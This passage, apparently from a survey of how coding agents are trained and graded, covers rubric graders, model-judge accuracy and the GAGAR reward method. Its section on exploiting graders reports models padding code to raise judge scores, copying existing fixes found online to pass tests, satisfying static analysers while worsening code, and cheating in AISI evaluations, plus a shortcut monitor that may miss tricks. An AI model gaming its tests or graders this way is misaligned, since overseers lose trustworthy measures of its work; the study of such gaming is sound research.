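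A rubric can name qualities that tests don't cover, but FrontierCode's maintainers needed more than 40 hours for each task. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, gave this work to an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent searches the repository, reads the relevant code and writes criteria of four types:

- **File changes:** the edits are small and in the right place.
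- **Specification:** the patch does what the issue asks.
- **Integrity:** the patch doesn't weaken tests or make sweeping unrelated changes.
- **Runtime:** the code should behave correctly when it runs.

Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3. GPT-5 marks each one as met or not met without running any code, and the score is the combined weight of the criteria met divided by the combined weight of all criteria.

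The model writes more specific rubric criteria when it can read the repository. Given only the issue, it wrote that a patch should change "the kbd role implementation file". After searching the code, it named the class and the file. Rubrics written without repository access were 1.4 to 4.0 points worse at choosing correct patches.

A rubric costs about 25 cents to write, and each patch costs 0.3 cents to grade. At Mechanize's figure of 320 attempts per task, the total is about $1.20 per task. When rubric scores were used to choose among 16 attempts by a Qwen3 coding model, the chosen patch passed the tests on 54.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 39.6% for a random choice and 65.6% for a perfect one. If one patch passes the tests and another fails, the passing patch gets the higher rubric score about 89% of the time.

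Sometimes a patch passes the tests but gets a low score. In the charting library Matplotlib, a program crashed because one function passed an empty value to code that needed a real object. An agent's patch made the receiving code return an empty box when it got an empty value. The crash stopped and the tests passed, but the function still passed the wrong value.

Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 examine rubric verdicts on 100 tasks to see how often the rubrics' objections were useful. When the tests passed but the rubric score was below 0.7, GPT-5 rated 54% of the objections useful. The other 46% had faults such as requiring one particular fix. Human reviewers might have rated the objections differently.

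The rubrics also gave the developers' own fixes an average of only 0.82 out of 1, partly because some criteria specified too exactly where the edits should go. In training, such criteria could teach a model to write patches the way Sonnet 4.5 would. So far, Raghavendra and colleagues have used the rubrics only to choose among finished attempts. They leave training to future work and cite gaming as one of the difficulties.

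### How accurate model judges are

Model judges are most reliable when the criterion is explicit. *ProjDevBench* (2026) compared a model's verdicts on whether code violated stated requirements with the majority view of human annotators. The model matched the majority view 85.2% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71.

He and colleagues compared model judges with individual human raters on subjective tasks: rating readability, code summaries and descriptions of changes. They measured how closely each agreed with the rest of the human panel. The best judges from the original studies scored below the human raters overall, and three newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, did not consistently improve on those judges.

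A judge can also rank models well while misjudging individual attempts. The Qwen Team had judges score web pages made by eight models. The judges' rankings of the models had a correlation of 0.81 to 0.91 with people's rankings. But when people compared individual pairs of pages, the judges agreed with them only 34% to 41% of the time. A judge's mistakes average out in a ranking based on hundreds of tasks, whereas GRPO depends on comparisons within a small group of attempts.

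Some errors are systematic, which makes them worse for training than random noise. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites research showing that judges favour longer answers and their own writing. It also cites a judge that was too strict because it demanded unnecessary error handling. Using that judge's scores as the reward would teach a model to add the redundant checks that METR's reviewers criticised. The added error handling could also cause bugs, since changes to error handling were among the best predictors of later failures in CodeThread.

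Shahidi and colleagues tried to correct a judge automatically. Their system compares the judge's verdicts with real outcomes, uses another model to analyze the disagreements, and rewrites the judge's instructions.

| Outcome the judge had to predict | Changes | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests pass or fail | 85 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Team merges or abandons the change, current workflow | 17 | 0.16 | 0.51 |
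| Team merges or abandons the change, older workflow | 16 | 0.50 | −0.02 |

Agreement here is measured with Scott's pi, where 0 again means chance. The judge improved on current work but no longer beat chance on older changes, which its previous instructions had suited. Both figures are very uncertain because they come from only 17 and 16 changes. Merge decisions are also imperfect labels, because teams abandon some good changes as duplicates or because other work has replaced them.

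Human reviewers also missed most of the patches that failed hidden tests. Shahidi and colleagues showed two teams of engineers a title, a summary and a patch for each of 56 tasks, and gave them about five minutes per task. Of the 36 patches that had failed their tests, one team missed 33 and the other missed 32. The engineers couldn't run the code or see the reference solution, which the judge in the first row of the table could. Reading a patch is therefore a poor substitute for running it, even for experts.

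### Training directly for code quality

A few 2026 projects have used judges to train coding models. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) replaced tests entirely with a judge that did not run the code, because most of the training tasks had no workspace in which to run tests. The model's correctness score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 41.9% to 44.3% with one agent design and from 49.8% to 50.8% with another.

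*Orchard* (2026) describes a reward that covers more of an engineer's work. Its rubric gives 15% of the weight to whether the patch is small and fixes the root cause, and 85% to how well the agent checked its own work, for example whether its tests would fail on a wrong patch. The published scores all rose during training, but they came from the same judge that supplied the reward. They would also have risen if the model had merely learned to produce what that judge scores highly.

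The most direct attempt comes from Xiaomi. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, call their method GAGAR. It keeps only tasks on which some attempts pass and some fail. A grading agent then opens all the attempts at a task together, compares the patches, reads the surrounding code and runs checks where it is unsure. It scores the passing patches on five criteria:

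| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| The approach suits the problem | 30% |
| The changes are precise and complete | 25% |
| The patch contains only necessary changes | 20% |
| Nothing else changes its behaviour | 15% |
| The code follows the project's conventions | 10% |

Each passing attempt then gets a factor between 0.2 and 1, based on its rank and any serious faults. GAGAR multiplies the attempt's advantage by this factor, then scales the passing attempts' advantages back up to their original total. Suppose three of six attempts pass. GAGAR doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so each passing attempt starts with an advantage of 0.5. If their factors are 1, 0.85 and 0.4, the average factor is 0.75, and the best attempt gets 0.5 × 1 ÷ 0.75 = 0.67. The others get 0.57 and 0.27, still well above the failed attempts, which remain at −0.5.

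The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) likewise recommends rewarding secondary goals only when the code runs correctly. The scaling also matters. When Dong and colleagues reduced the advantages without restoring the total, the agent's attempts became much longer and its scores became unstable.

Two copies of a model were trained, one with GAGAR and one with tests alone. After 28 training steps, the GAGAR copy solved 62.2% of DeepSWE and the tests-only copy solved 50.2%. That 12-point difference exaggerates the benefit, because the tests-only copy had reached 58.5% at step 20 and was getting rapidly worse. The GAGAR copy took 16% fewer turns per task at step 28, and its score later peaked at 63.4%. Rewarding quality at least did not reduce correctness.

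Dong and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 compare the code quality of solutions to 30 tasks without telling it which copy had written them. Among solutions that passed the tests, GAGAR's had an average win rate of 69.8%. Its mean quality score was 4.03 out of 5, compared with 3.70 for the copy trained on tests alone.

No human reviewers took part, so the study doesn't show whether maintainers would notice a difference. Opus 5 used the same five criteria as the grader in training, and it had been the grader in an early version of GAGAR, so the two may miss the same problems. The comparison also took place at step 28, when the other copy was already deteriorating. A blind review by maintainers, with each copy at its best, would be a stronger test.

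Human evaluators did see an improvement in a different kind of work, building web pages. The Qwen Team built a judge that tests pages by using them. A model lists the clicks, scrolling and typing needed to test a page, a browser carries them out, and the judge scores the recording and the code. The team had a model make four versions of each page and trained it further on the ones this judge selected. The model's score on the team's human-evaluation benchmark rose from 78 to 84. That benchmark measures how good the pages are for their users, so the higher score is little evidence of how easy the code is to maintain.

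### How models exploit their graders

The Qwen Team built the interactive judge partly because its predecessors, which saw only source code and screenshots, were easy to exploit. The model in training learned to raise its score by writing more and more code for the page's style and behaviour. With the interactive judge as the reward, the length of the model's output stayed stable.

Tests can also reward shortcuts, such as finding the original fix online. In another experiment, the Qwen Team looked for such shortcuts in a model's attempts at coding tasks. Only 4.3% of attempts retrieved an existing solution, but 72% of those passed the tests, compared with 60% of all attempts. Because these attempts earned above-average rewards, training tended to reinforce them.

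The team then added a monitor that reads each attempt's commands and lowers the reward for suspicious ones. A reviewing agent searches for new tricks during training and updates the monitor.

| Average over three SWE-bench versions | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests using a shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed the tests without one | 40.2% | 60.5% |

Without the monitor, the test score could stay high late in training while the share of honest solutions fell sharply. The improvement with the monitor is large, but the monitor is also used to classify solutions as shortcuts, so any trick it misses is counted as honest work in the second row.

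Quality measures can encourage the same behaviour. The 628 studies that Kadam reviewed include reports of models that learned to write trivial code, and of fixes that satisfied a static analyser but not human reviewers. In Kadam's own experiments, agents that kept revising their code in response to an analyser got fewer warnings, but a model judge rated the resulting code lower for every model tested.

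Models also cheat after training is finished. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. It warns that a model that cheats may appear to have a skill when it has only exploited the task or its environment. This cheating doesn't by itself show that training rewards caused it.

### Better environments as the remedy

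Companies that build RL environments argue that the solution is to build better ones. In *Introducing GBA Eval*, Yang, Erdil and Besiroglu (2026) of Mechanize write that poor benchmarks and environments are a major barrier to improving models. They recommend putting quality before quantity, and they criticise rubrics so vague that scores vary widely with how a judge reads them. Mechanize sells such environments, so it has a financial interest in this view.

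*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) independently supports part of this argument. It audited SWE-Gym, a public collection of training tasks, and found that 55% of the tasks judged had a test that rejects correct fixes. Models trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two other benchmarks than models trained on the originals.

Simply dropping tasks that every attempt passes or every attempt fails brought no such gain, because GRPO already assigns zero advantage to every attempt at those tasks. A faulty test that rejects every attempt therefore wastes computing time but does no other harm. A test that accepts some correct fixes and rejects others is harmful because training then discourages good work. A filter based on pass rates keeps such a task because its mixed results resemble those of a usefully difficult one.

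In Mechanize's GBA Eval, a model has to write an emulator, a program that runs games made for the handheld Game Boy Advance console. The grader feeds the same recorded button presses to the new emulator and to an established one, then compares their pictures frame by frame. This works because the console has no clock or other source of randomness, so the same presses always produce the same game. The comparison is a strict test of whether the emulator works, but like ProgramBench's tests, it doesn't cover how well the code is organised.
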